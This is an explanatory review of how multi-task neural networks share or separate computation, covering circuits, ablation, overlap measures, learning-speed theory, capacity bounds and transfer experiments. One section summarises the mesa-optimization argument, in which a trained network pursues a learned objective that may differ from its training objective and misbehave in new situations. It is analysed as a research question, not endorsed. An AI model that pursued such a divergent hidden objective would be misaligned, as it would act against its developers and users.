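# Shared computation and task-specific modules in networks trained on many tasks

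## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer

A multi-task network is a single neural network that learns to do several tasks with one set of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. A large language model is a familiar example. It uses the same billions of weights to translate French, add numbers and complete computer code. A multi-task network may have separate machinery for each task, a stock of parts that different tasks combine in different ways, or one procedure that handles every task once it has information about which one to do. These possibilities can produce identical behavior, so researchers have to study how training goes and what happens inside the network to tell them apart.

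### The parts of a network

Training sets the weights using gradients. A loss function scores how wrong the network's output is on an example, and the gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose the gradient on one weight is +0.3 for an addition problem and −0.2 for a French sentence. They sum to +0.1, so training lowers the weight, which improves the output on the addition problem and makes it slightly worse on the French sentence. If the two gradients on another weight have the same sign, one step helps both.

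Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own result back in. Attention heads move information between tokens. For instance, a head at the end of "Robert gave a ring to" can fetch a name from earlier in the text. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks work on each token separately and contain the neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and outputs one number, its activation.

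Some neurons have a function that is easy to state. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found one that is active on French text and nearly silent elsewhere. Many others respond to unrelated things because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. In the early layers of one model, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that all respond to the phrase "social security" and to many other things. None of the three identifies the phrase alone, but the sum of their activations does so almost perfectly.

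### Circuits, ablation and overlap

A circuit is a small set of a network's parts that causes its behaviour on a task. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, traced one in GPT2-Medium, an early language model. In an example of the task, the text introduces Matthew and Robert and continues with "Robert gave a ring to". The model should supply "Matthew". Some attention heads detect that "Robert" has occurred twice. Inhibition heads turn this into a signal against attending to "Robert", so the mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

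Researchers test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means switching it off or replacing its activation, and seeing which abilities suffer. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed a French neuron at zero in a model with 70 million weights, the loss on French text rose by 8%, while other text was nearly unaffected. In a model with 6.9 billion weights, the same kind of ablation raised the loss by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 524,000 neurons and the smaller one about 12,000, so a tiny effect from one neuron is poor evidence on whether the larger model has machinery specific to French.

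Setting a neuron to zero may also do damage by itself, because zero can be a value the neuron seldom takes in normal operation. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) therefore uses mean ablation, which sets German-language neurons to their average activation instead. Because removing almost any part of a network reduces its capacity somewhat, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each ablation with an ablation of randomly chosen parts, equal in number and of the same types. Only the damage beyond that caused by the random ablation is attributed to the circuit.

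The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of parts that both tasks use divided by the number that either uses:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two circuits is the number of parts they share divided by the number of parts that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Two circuits of 100 parts each that share 50 score 50/150, or 0.33, even though half of each circuit is shared. Merullo and colleagues compared the name task with one in which the model must state the colour of an object mentioned earlier. The two circuits shared 25 attention heads, while four appeared only in the name circuit and three only in the colour circuit, so the overlap is 25/32, or 0.78.

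### Three answers and an invented count

Merullo and colleagues describe the worst case for anyone trying to understand such a model, in which "every different task is handled idiomatically" and each task has its own machinery, with nothing shared. Their own result suggests that components are reused, since the heads that copy a name also copy a colour. A model could also use one general procedure for many tasks, as some game-playing programs do. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) note in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that the same strategy, a tree search guided by heuristics, works for Go, chess and shogi, even though their rules differ.

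An example with invented numbers shows the differences, where a "unit" is whatever part one chooses to count. Suppose a specialist takes 100 units. A network with reused components has eight of them, at 80 units each, plus 10 units of wiring per task to connect the right ones. A general procedure takes 300 units, plus 2 per task to identify the task.

| | Ten tasks | An eleventh task adds | *n* tasks | 100 tasks |
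|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library of specialists | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 100 | 100*n* | 10,000 |
| Reused components | 8 × 80 + 10 × 10 = 740 | 10 | 640 + 10*n* | 1,640 |
| One general procedure | 300 + 10 × 2 = 320 | 2 | 300 + 2*n* | 500 |

Sharing requires a fixed number of units, so it saves units only when there are enough tasks. With three tasks, the library needs 300 units and the general procedure 306. The library needs fewer units than reused components up to seven tasks (700 against 710), but more at eight. Gradient descent lowers the loss without minimizing the number of units, so a network with spare capacity may keep a solution that uses more units than necessary.

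### What each answer predicts

**Growth.** A network fixed at 1,000 units has room for ten tasks if it uses a library of specialists, 36 if it reuses components, and 350 if it uses a general procedure. As tasks are added without enlarging the network, performance on the old ones should soon start to fall with a library, but should hardly change for a long time with a general procedure. Superposition makes this prediction less clear-cut, because specialists can share neurons with some interference, so a library can need fewer neurons than the count suggests.

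With a library, the network must learn the eleventh task from nothing, which takes 100 units however many tasks came before. With reused components, it has to learn only 10 units of wiring if the existing eight components suffice. If the task needs a ninth component, the network must learn 80 + 10 = 90 units, nearly as many as for a specialist. Slow learning on one new task is therefore weak evidence for a library. A fairer test uses several new tasks, including some that recombine what the old tasks required. The general procedure needs only 2 units, and it may need no change to the weights if the prompt can describe the task.

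Ablating one specialist in a library causes one task to fail and leaves the other nine intact. If the network instead reuses components, and each task draws on four of the eight, then an average component serves five tasks, and removing it should harm only those five. Damaging the 300 units of a general procedure should harm all ten tasks.

The same assumptions give an overlap index of 0 between two specialists. Two tasks that each use four components have two in common on average, so they share 160 of the 500 units that either uses, an index of 0.32. Under a general procedure, the index is 300/304, or 0.99.

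In each of the three networks, removing a small set of units can ruin exactly one task. Those units are the task's 100-unit specialist in one network, its 10 units of wiring in another, and the 2 units that identify it to the general procedure in the third. Finding a small set of parts that only one task needs therefore does not establish that the task has a specialist. It helps to run the reverse test as well, keeping those parts and removing everything that serves only other tasks or several tasks at once. A specialist should still perform its task after this, but the 10 units of wiring should not, because the parts they connect are gone.

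Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, tested whether trained networks contain removable components. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images under a rule with two conditions, for example that one shape lies inside another and that the two touch. If a network computes the conditions separately, removing the part that computes "inside" should leave "touching" largely intact. If it has learned a template for the combination, the removal should impair both equally. Many of the models did contain separable parts, though in most the separation was imperfect. This makes components a realistic possibility, but both conditions belonged to one task, and the experiment did not test whether other tasks would reuse the parts.

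Real networks may also share computation among some tasks and use separate modules for others. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, located the most important neurons for 46 tasks in six language models. The average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain, such as two kinds of social reasoning, and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. Ablating one task's neurons cut accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The models seem to share computation within a domain and to use something closer to separate modules for different domains.

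### Why the answer matters

One well-known argument about the risks of advanced AI depends on what computation tasks can share. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process that selects a network's weights, such as gradient descent, the base optimizer. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself searches for options that score well on an objective it represents, called the mesa-objective. Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective, so it may differ from the training objective and lead to bad behaviour in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues argue that diverse training favours mesa-optimizers, because the base optimizer has to divide its tuning among all the training situations, while a network that searches can apply all of its search to the current one.

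In Hubinger and colleagues' model of this argument, each situation requires "a completely distinct policy", whereas the amount of learning that search requires barely depends on the number of situations. In terms of the ten-task count, the model treats ready-made heuristics as a library and search as a general procedure. It omits the table's middle row, where heuristics are assembled from reused components. If that is possible, each new situation requires 10 units rather than 100, and the pull towards search at a given level of diversity is weaker than the model implies. Hubinger and colleagues themselves call it a toy model with questionable simplifications. Evidence that a network has learned a general procedure would not show that it searches, since column addition works for every pair of numbers without any search.

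### Shared weights, shared representations, shared algorithms

People call computation "shared" when two tasks use the same weights, depend on the same heads, or run the same algorithm. Tasks in a multi-task network share weights by definition, and finding that two tasks depend on the same heads doesn't establish what those heads do. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave two models prompts that stated three facts and asked about Fact 1. They then edited the activations early in the network, using the average difference between prompts that ask about Fact 2 and prompts that ask about Fact 1. The written question stayed the same, but later heads that had responded to Fact 1 now responded to Fact 2, and the answer switched in every case where the two facts called for different answers. So the same heads can do different work when only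 the task changes. One could still describe both tasks as a single procedure, "look up fact number *k*", with a different *k*, and under that description they share an algorithm.

Tasks may also share a component only because it does general processing that most inputs need. Li and Subramani found 17 components that appeared in the circuits for all six of their tasks in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were whole MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. This overlap is weak evidence that the model adds numbers and answers science questions by the same method.

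Shared representations are similar patterns of activation, and they too can vary independently of what a network computes. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) prove this for two-layer linear networks in *Not all solutions are created equal*. Such a network computes y = W₂W₁x, with the hidden representation W₁x. For any invertible matrix G, the weights W₂G⁻¹ and GW₁ give exactly the same outputs from a different hidden representation. Changing only W₂ changes the function but leaves the representation the same. However, Braun and colleagues find that networks that must withstand noise in their weights have much less freedom, and their representations have to fit the task.

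Two tasks share an algorithm if the network solves them by the same steps, even if it runs those steps in separate neurons. Showing this takes an intervention whose effect on one task can be predicted from what is known about the other. Merullo and colleagues did this by making four attention heads act in the colour task as they do in the name task. Accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the name-task circuit.

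Researchers also choose what counts as one task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) split four standard test tasks into 32 variants and found that a circuit located on one variant often failed to explain the model's behaviour on another variant of the same task. The median overlap between two variants' circuits was 0.45 when neither circuit explained the other variant, and 0.54 when both did. The ten tasks counted above could therefore be thirty, or four, if tasks were divided according to how the network computes them.

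## Working out beforehand whether tasks should share

Theory gives some basis for predicting, before training, whether a network's tasks will share computation or use separate modules. The predictions depend on what the tasks have in common, how the network is wired and how wide its layers are. Several concern what gradient descent learns fastest.

### The neural race

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, analysed gated deep linear networks. Their neurons only compute weighted sums, and gates switch some neurons or connections off depending on the example. The gates let the network compute nonlinear functions, but each pathway from input to output stays linear, so one can derive the course of learning mathematically.

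Their main example has M input domains and M output domains, and each task maps one input domain to one output domain. With M = 10, the inputs could be ten cameras that see the same few objects, and the outputs ten displays that each list an object's properties, which makes 100 tasks. A network could send all 100 through one shared hidden layer or give each task its own hidden pathway. Both solutions reach zero training error.

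They differ in speed. A weight that serves many similar tasks gets many pushes in the same direction, one from each pathway that runs through it. For a hidden layer that serves P of the M² tasks, Saxe and colleagues derive

τ db₁/dt = (√P / M²) · b₂b₁ · (s − b₂b₁²d)

τ db₂/dt = (P / M²) · b₁² · (s − b₂b₁²d)

Here b₁ is the strength of the input and output weights, b₂ is the strength of the hidden weights, s and d describe correlations in the data, and τ sets the time scale. The bracket shrinks to zero as the error disappears. With ten domains, a pathway that serves one task has a factor of 1/100 in both equations. If it serves all 100 tasks, the factor is 10/100 for the input and output weights and 100/100 for the hidden weights. From the same starting weights, the shared hidden layer therefore begins learning 100 times as fast as the hidden layer of a single-task pathway.

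If a network has both shared and task-specific pathways, the shared one learns first and reduces the error. This leaves the task-specific ones little to correct, so they stop learning. The network ends up sharing even though the loss has no term that favours it.

One can test this by leaving some tasks out of training. If camera 3 and display 7 both use the shared code, the network should handle that pair without training on it. In the toy network, this worked reliably once training covered roughly 40% of the outputs for each input. Below that, the shared solution's lead was too small. Saxe and colleagues found about the same threshold when they made tasks by transforming the images and labels of handwritten digits (10,000 tasks) and small photographs (1,600 tasks).

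However, they set the gates by hand, so the networks never had to learn which input mattered. The initial weights also had to be small. With large initial weights, the networks still learned every task they were trained on but failed on untrained pairs, because each input domain kept its own random code.

### When the network has to learn its own gates

A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so its weights determine which examples switch it on. In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained ReLU networks to list an item's properties in one of three contexts. Some properties applied in every context and others in only one.

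Jarvis and colleagues found that such a network developed no neurons specific to a single context. One group of neurons was active in all three contexts and learned the average output. Three other groups were each active in two contexts. In context 1, for example, the group for contexts 1 and 2 and the group for contexts 1 and 3 were active, while the group for contexts 2 and 3 was off. Each group produced some wrong properties, which the other active groups cancelled.

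The pattern continued with four and five contexts, and a network with C contexts had C such groups, each active in all but one context. This extreme reuse of components makes ablation awkward to interpret. In a five-context network, removing one group should damage performance in four contexts. The network answers correctly in every context without having a group that specializes in any one of them.

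The explanation is again learning speed. Jarvis and colleagues proved that removing an input feature or output label from a pathway cannot strengthen the main correlation that the pathway learns from, so pathways with more features and labels learn at least as fast. They then simulated the remaining options, and groups active in two contexts outperformed groups active in one.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that the solution a network learns fastest is not always the simplest. A flat boundary can separate the experiment's four points whenever a margin Δ is above zero, but the ReLU network switched to a nonlinear boundary once Δ fell below about √(2/3), or 0.82, because the nonlinear solution was faster to learn. Counting units, as in the ten-task table, would not have predicted this switch.

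All of this comes from small networks. When a second hidden layer was added, the first layer became fully shared and the second kept its two-context groups, although the timing of learning varied between runs. The method is informative only when a few groups explain the whole network, which may not be true of a large one.

### A structured task next to a memory task

Sharing can also do harm. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, studied eight objects defined by three binary features, such as size, shape and colour. Some outputs depend only on the features, while others are unique to each object, so the network has to memorise them. Three suitable objects are enough for a network to learn the feature rule in isolation, and four objects drawn at random are enough 91% of the time.

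An ordinary linear network never learns the rule in isolation, because the objects' features and identities are correlated and learning one target changes the mapping for the other. Separate hidden layers for the two kinds of output helped, but the networks learned the rule in isolation only when the architecture perfectly separated both inputs and outputs.

Jarvis and colleagues tested this with images of three handwritten digits side by side. One label named each digit, and the other treated the whole number as one of 1,000 unrelated classes. A convolutional network with shared layers generalised worse on the digit labels than a network split into two parallel halves, whose test error on them was near zero. This supports the claim that a shared hidden layer does harm. The split network divided the outputs but not the image, so the experiment did not test the stricter requirement about inputs.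 Practical networks may need less separation than the linear theory requires.

This fits with the neural race because the tasks have different requirements. The camera-and-display tasks all need the same information about the object, whereas here one task needs a rule and the other needs a memory of individual cases. *How Can Knowledge of a Task's Modular Structure Improve Generalization* (Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis, 2025) examines tasks built from known sub-functions. Networks with reusable modules learned these tasks more efficiently than dense networks and generalised better, especially when data were scarce. The experimenters supplied the structure, though, so this is evidence that modules are useful but not much evidence about whether training finds them.

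### Learning tasks together or one after another

Lippl and Lindsey (2024), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, compare joint training with fine-tuning, in which a network learns one task and then another. Earlier theory distinguished a lazy regime, in which the hidden features barely change, from a rich one, in which the network builds a few features suited to the task. Lippl and Lindsey find that both joint training and fine-tuning favour using few features and sharing features with the other task, and that these two preferences trade off directly against each other.

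Fine-tuning also has a regime called nested feature selection, in which the new task relies on a small subset of the old features. This regime is much narrower for joint training. The mathematics covers simple linear networks and networks with one hidden ReLU layer, but Lippl and Lindsey also found signs of the regime in deep image classifiers. A fine-tuned task could therefore depend on a small, distinctive set of parts that all came from earlier training.

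### Two tasks at once

So far the network has done one task at a time. Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, consider what happens when it must do several tasks in a single pass from input to output. Their simulated drone has two inputs, a GPS position and a camera image, and two outputs, a location in the image and a type of object. Each pairing of an input with an output is a task, so there are four tasks.

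Suppose the drone has one hidden code for each input, and both outputs read both codes. A task signal switches on the code and the output that the task needs. If the drone does GPS-to-location and image-to-object at the same time, both codes and both outputs are on, so the image code also affects the location output.

In an example with invented numbers, a positive location score means "top of the image" and a negative one means "bottom". The GPS code contributes +1.0, and the image code, which comes from a whale near the bottom, contributes −1.5. The score is +1.0, which is correct, when only the GPS-to-location task is on, but turning on both tasks changes it to −0.5, which is wrong.

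Giving each of the four tasks its own hidden code, used only by that task's output, avoids the collision and keeps the location score at +1.0. But the drone then needs four codes instead of two. In general, a network with N inputs and K outputs needs N × K codes instead of N. Each code is also trained on one task instead of two, so learning is slower.

Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017), in *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, turn this into a count of the most tasks a network can do at once. Two tasks conflict if they share an input or an output, or if a third task links the input of one to the output of the other. The count is the size of the largest set of tasks with no conflicts. For the drone, it is one. If the drone had learned neither GPS-to-object nor image-to-location, the count would be two, so learning more tasks can reduce how many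 it can do at once.

Petri and colleagues trained 480 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks. The predicted count agreed almost perfectly with the largest number of tasks each network could do together at over 90% accuracy. They also derived that this maximum grows in proportion to network size, while the expected number in an unpredictable environment grows far more slowly.

The best compromise therefore depends on the environment, so *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) treats it as an optimisation problem. Training also matters, because according to Ravi and colleagues, practising tasks one at a time generally produces shared codes, whereas practising them simultaneously produces separate ones. *On the Impact of Representation Sharing on Parallel Processing* (Mittenbühler, Wientjes and Musslick, 2026) still describes the same trade-off. A network that only does one task per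 pass doesn't face this trade-off, so its tasks should share.

### Changing goals and costly connections

In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon (2005) used simulated evolution instead of gradient descent to produce logic circuits for goals such as "exactly one of X and Y is on, and exactly one of Z and W is on". Every 20 generations they switched the goal, for example by replacing the middle "and" with "or". Both goals need the same two "exactly one" computations.

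When the goal switches to another with the same subgoals, a circuit that computes each subgoal in a separate part can adapt by changing how it combines them. A circuit without separate parts has to change much more. Repeated switching therefore favours circuits that are easy to rewire, and Kashtan and Alon found that modular circuits evolved. Circuits that evolved under a fixed goal were typically not modular, and switching between goals without common subgoals did not produce modules either.

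Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks without changing the goal. They trained small networks by evolution to recognise patterns on the left and right halves of an artificial retina, and selected for low connection costs as well as performance. These networks became more modular than networks selected for performance alone. Connections between the two halves add to the cost, and much of the task doesn't need them.

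It is unclear how far either result applies to large trained networks. Joint training usually mixes the tasks instead of alternating between them for long periods, so the network does not repeatedly have to adapt quickly. A standard loss also does not penalize the length or number of connections. Common subgoals among a language model's tasks are not enough reason to expect it to contain modules.

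### How many small circuits fit

Limited capacity can force tasks to share, but a network has more capacity than its number of neurons suggests. In *Neural Collapse in Multi-Task Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify the same input in several ways. Each task's classifier settled into a set of directions orthogonal to those of the other tasks, and the shared features became a sum of the parts each task needed. Tasks can therefore use the same neurons while keeping their information separate. A ten-class classifier takes up nine dimensions in this arrangement, so ten such tasks need 90. When tasks are correlated, their features become more aligned.

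Superposition relaxes the requirement of exact orthogonality. If small circuits d neurons wide each have their own neurons, a network of width D can fit D/d of them. But between two layers, a small circuit has d² weights and the large network has D², so counting weights gives a limit of about (D/d)². With D = 1,000 and d = 10, this is 10,000 circuits instead of 100. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) describes a way to compress many small networks into a larger one, where the limit depends on the small networks' total number of weights rather than neurons.

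This requires that few circuits are active at once. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√1,000, or about 0.03. If ten other circuits are active and each adds one signal of normal strength, the interference is about √10 × 0.03, or 0.1. With a thousand active, it is about 1, as large as the signal. The errors must also stay small from layer to layer. Even if such a network can be constructed mathematically, gradient descent may not find it.

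If the assumptions hold, doubling the width makes room for about four times as many specialists.

### When one shared representation stops sufficing

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, counts information instead of circuits. Let Z be a shared representation that can carry at most C bits about the input, and let Yₜ be the correct answer to task t. Then

Σₜ I(Z; Yₜ) ≤ C + TC

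The left side adds up how many bits Z gives about each answer. TC, the total correlation, measures how much the answers overlap. For ten unrelated yes-or-no tasks with one bit each, TC is zero, and Z needs ten bits to support all of them. If Z carries only five bits, it gives at most half a bit per task on average. If all ten answers are always the same, TC is nine bits and one bit in Z is enough. Without overlap, Z's capacity has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

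The bound depends on the tasks' answers, though, not on the procedure that produces them. For example, the answers to whether one number is even and whether an unrelated number is even are independent, so TC is zero, but one procedure can compute both. A network that knows which task it faces also needs to carry only that task's answer, and Khan has a version of the bound that accounts for this side information. Low overlap between answers is therefore a reason to expect a crowded representation, but much weaker evidence of separate algorithms.

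Khan also proves that sharing within clusters of tasks beats sharing among all of them exactly when the interference it removes exceeds the useful overlap it loses. He tested this on BERT, an older language model, using small trainable adapters whose rank limits their capacity. On twelve emotion labels at a total rank of 8, clustered adapters scored 0.821 and one shared adapter scored 0.708, where 0.5 is chance. The shared adapter did no better at rank 32 (0.682), so a lack of capacity is unlikely to fully explain the gap. On eight more varied language tasks, the gap was small (0.723 against 0.712).

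Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, look for the width at which one representation becomes sufficient. They use two easy tasks, which copy an input bit, and two hard ones, which report whether two bits differ. They train a separate network for each pairing of a task from family A with one from family B, each family having one easy and one hard task. For each pairing, E is the average product of the two outcomes, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They then compute

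S = E(easy, easy) + E(easy, hard) + E(hard, easy) − E(hard, hard)

S cannot exceed 2 if each task's outcomes are the same whichever partner it has. With three hidden neurons, S averaged 1.00 + 0.91 + 0.93 − 0.53 = 2.31. The two tasks' gradients on the shared weights also opposed each other most strongly at this width. With seven or more neurons, every task succeeded and S was exactly 2.

The name comes from a theorem in physics. The finding is that three neurons are nearly enough for a hard task paired with an easy one, but too few for two hard tasks. Wu and colleagues point out that a single network with all four outputs could never score above 2, so the statistic compares separately trained networks. A value below 2 doesn't show that tasks are compatible, since networks that fail at everything score near zero.

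The same rise and fall appeared with larger models. For a varied set of tasks in BERT, S peaked at 2.22 with adapters of rank 2 and returned to about 2 at rank 16. In Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights, the peak was only 2.05. For four versions of one task in different languages, S never exceeded 2. Wu and colleagues paired examples at random in these language experiments, so E should be close to a product of two terms that depend only on accuracy. One could therefore probably learn nearly as much from the accuracies of each pairing as from S.

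### A checklist

"Toy only" in the table means that the support comes from small artificial networks or from mathematics.

| Property of the tasks or network | Prediction | Tested in |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks need the same intermediate information, and training covers many combinations | Share | Toy networks and altered image datasets, with gates set by hand |
| The same items recur in several contexts | Reuse parts across most contexts, with no context specialists | Toy only, up to five contexts |
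| One task follows a rule and another requires memorising cases | Splitting helps, but training may not produce it | Linear networks and one digit-image task |
| A new task comes after pretraining, with suitably scaled weights | Reuse a small subset of old features | Simple networks and image classifiers |
| Tasks must run in the same pass | Split | Small networks and a simulated drone |
| Goals alternate but keep common subgoals, or connections are costly | Form modules, which several goals may reuse | Toy only, by simulated evolution |
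| Many small tasks, few active at once, in a wide network | Specialists fit, so there is little pressure to share | Toy only, mostly mathematics |
| Answers have little in common and shared capacity is small | Split, or share within clusters | Toy networks, BERT and Qwen3-8B, mostly through adapters |

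## Testing whether tasks help or hurt each other in training

Researchers can check predictions like these without looking inside the network. The most direct way is to train networks on the tasks separately and together, then compare the results. If training on task B makes a network better at task A, the two tasks probably use something in common. If the joint network is worse at A than a network trained on A alone, researchers call this negative transfer. A second test compares the tasks' gradients during a single joint run, which takes much less compute but is harder to interpret.

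### Transfer tables

To fill in a transfer table, one trains each task alone, then each pair of tasks, then all of them together. Here is one with invented test errors, in percent:

| Error on | Alone | With A | With B | With C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10.0 | – | 9.0 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| Task B | 12.0 | 11.0 | – | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| Task C | 8.0 | 9.5 | 8.0 | – | 9.4 |

Tasks A and B help each other, A and C harm each other, and B and C have no effect on each other. The best arrangement is one network for A and B and another for C. This gives a total error of 28.0, compared with 30.0 for three separate networks and 31.0 for one network trained on all three.

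A zero effect, like that between B and C, doesn't show whether two tasks share computation, even if every other pair also has zero effect. The tasks may use separate specialists in a network with plenty of room for both, or they may share a general procedure that the network can learn completely from either task alone.

Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997) argued that a network generalises better on related tasks when it learns them in parallel with a shared representation. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2020), Standley, Zamir and colleagues studied when computer-vision tasks cooperate or compete. They then divided the tasks among a few networks, grouping tasks that cooperated and separating those that competed.

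The number of training runs grows quickly with the number of tasks. Three tasks need 7 runs, ten need 56 and forty need 821, not counting repeats to measure how much the results vary. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (Fifty et al., 2021) avoids most of these runs by training all tasks together once. During that run, the method measures how a step on one task's gradient would change another task's loss. For example, if a trial step for task A lowers task B's loss from 2.0 to 1.9, A helps B by 5% at that point in training.

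Patapati and Noronha (2025), in *Graph Coloring for Multi-Task Learning*, point out that pairwise scores become noisy and require more computation as the number of tasks grows, and that groups fixed in advance go out of date as the network learns. Their method measures gradient conflict at intervals and regroups the tasks so that strongly conflicting ones never share a training step. They report gains on six datasets. If the best grouping changes during training, though, final results don't show when two tasks helped each other.

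### How a missing control creates negative transfer

Suppose three networks with 300 neurons each, one per task, do better than a single 300-neuron network trained on all three tasks. The separate networks have 900 neurons in total, so the joint network may do worse only because it has too few neurons for all three tasks. Giving the separate networks 100 neurons each makes the totals equal, but 100 neurons may be too few for a hard task. I would not trust either comparison at only one size, and it is safer to repeat both at several.

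An experiment by Wu and colleagues illustrates how much size matters. They trained convolutional networks on images with one digit on the left and another on the right. One task was to name the left digit. The other was either easy (deciding whether the right digit was a 1) or hard (naming the right digit).

In networks with five shared layers and a base width of four channels, accuracy on the left digit was 87.5% with the easy partner and 59.5% with the hard one. With eight channels, accuracy was 99.5% and 93.5%, and with sixteen, the network named every left digit correctly with either partner. Testing only the smallest network would have suggested that the two naming tasks were badly incompatible.

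The direction of the effect can also change with the number of channels. In networks with three shared layers and eight channels, the left-digit task did slightly better with the hard partner (30.5%) than with the easy one (26.4%). With 96 channels, it did much worse with the hard partner (54.5% against 71.3%). Perhaps training on the hard partner produces useful features when the network can barely do either task, and takes up needed capacity only in wider networks. These accuracies are on the training images, so they measure how well the networks fit the data, not how well they generalised. Still, they suggest that negative transfer depends on the network as well as the pair of tasks.

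Unequal amounts of data per task can also make tasks appear to interfere when they don't. Suppose two tasks have no effect on each other, and each has an error of 200/√n percent after n examples. A network trained on one task with 10,000 examples has an error of 2.0%. If a joint run also uses 10,000 examples in total, split evenly, each task gets 5,000 and its error is 2.8%, which is 41% higher.

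Minot and Schneider (2025), in *AIM*, trained networks to predict several properties of small molecules. Networks trained jointly on 10,000 molecules, using the plain sum of the task losses, had average errors 589% above those of single-task models. With 100,000 molecules, their errors were 164% above. But the single-task models had the full dataset of about 134,000 molecules. The comparison is reasonable for ranking methods of joint training, which is how Minot and Schneider used it, but it does not measure negative transfer because the amounts of data differ.

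The last control is tuning. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, simulated a common shortcut, in which researchers try only three learning rates, each ten times the one before. They shifted the whole grid slightly up or down and recorded the best result each time. The standard deviation of these results was six to seven times that of repeated runs with different random seeds. If the single-task networks get a good learning rate and the joint network a poor one, the comparison will appear to show negative transfer. Using more seeds won't reveal the mistake, because every joint run uses the same poor learning rate.

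Missing controls can also make tasks look more helpful than they are. *TRINITY* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to find highlights in personal videos, with one task each for notable events, attractive scenery and emotional moments. A backbone here is the main stack of layers that processes the video. The scores below use a strict measure that counts only the top 15% of a video as highlights, and higher is better.

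| Training | Events | Scenery | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, one backbone | 32.85 | 43.16 | 61.05 |
| All tasks, one shared backbone | 37.97 | 44.41 | 65.20 |
| Three independent backbones | 37.54 | 44.78 | 63.27 |
| All tasks, one shared and three private backbones | 40.98 | 58.74 | 67.42 |

Whether the tasks help each other depends on the baseline and the measure. Compared with the single-task results, the shared backbone seems to help on every task. Compared with independent backbones, it scores 0.4 points higher on events and 1.9 higher on emotion, but 0.4 lower on scenery. On a looser measure that counts the top 50% of a video, it scores 0.6 to 0.9 points lower than the independent backbones on all three tasks.

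The jointly trained network in the bottom row scores 8.1 points higher on events than the single-task network, but only 0.7 of those points come from training on the other two tasks. Chen and colleagues also trained the same four-backbone architecture on events alone, and it scored 40.25, so the rest of the gain comes from the change of architecture.

### Comparing gradients

If two tasks push the shared weights in opposite directions, one might expect them to harm each other. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of their gradients g₁ and g₂:

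cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

The cosine similarity between two tasks' gradients is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are exactly opposed. The tasks are in gradient conflict when the similarity is negative, which means a small gradient step on one task's loss alone raises the other's loss. The conflict rate is the share of recorded training steps at which the gradients conflict.

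Suppose a network has two shared weights, and the loss gradients for its two tasks are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−0.5, 1). The dot product is −0.5 and the cosine is −0.45, so the tasks conflict. Ordinary training adds the gradients to get (0.5, 1) and subtracts η times this sum from the weights, where η is a small learning rate. To a first approximation, task 1's loss falls by 0.5η and task 2's by 0.75η, so both tasks improve despite the conflict.

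The plain sum would harm task 1 only if task 2's gradient were longer. If it were four times as long, (−2, 4), the sum would be (−1, 4) and task 1's loss would rise by η. Both cases count equally toward a conflict rate, although only the longer gradient harms task 1.

Yu and colleagues proposed a remedy called PCGrad in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020). When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other:

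g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂ = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₂ · g₁ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁ = (−0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

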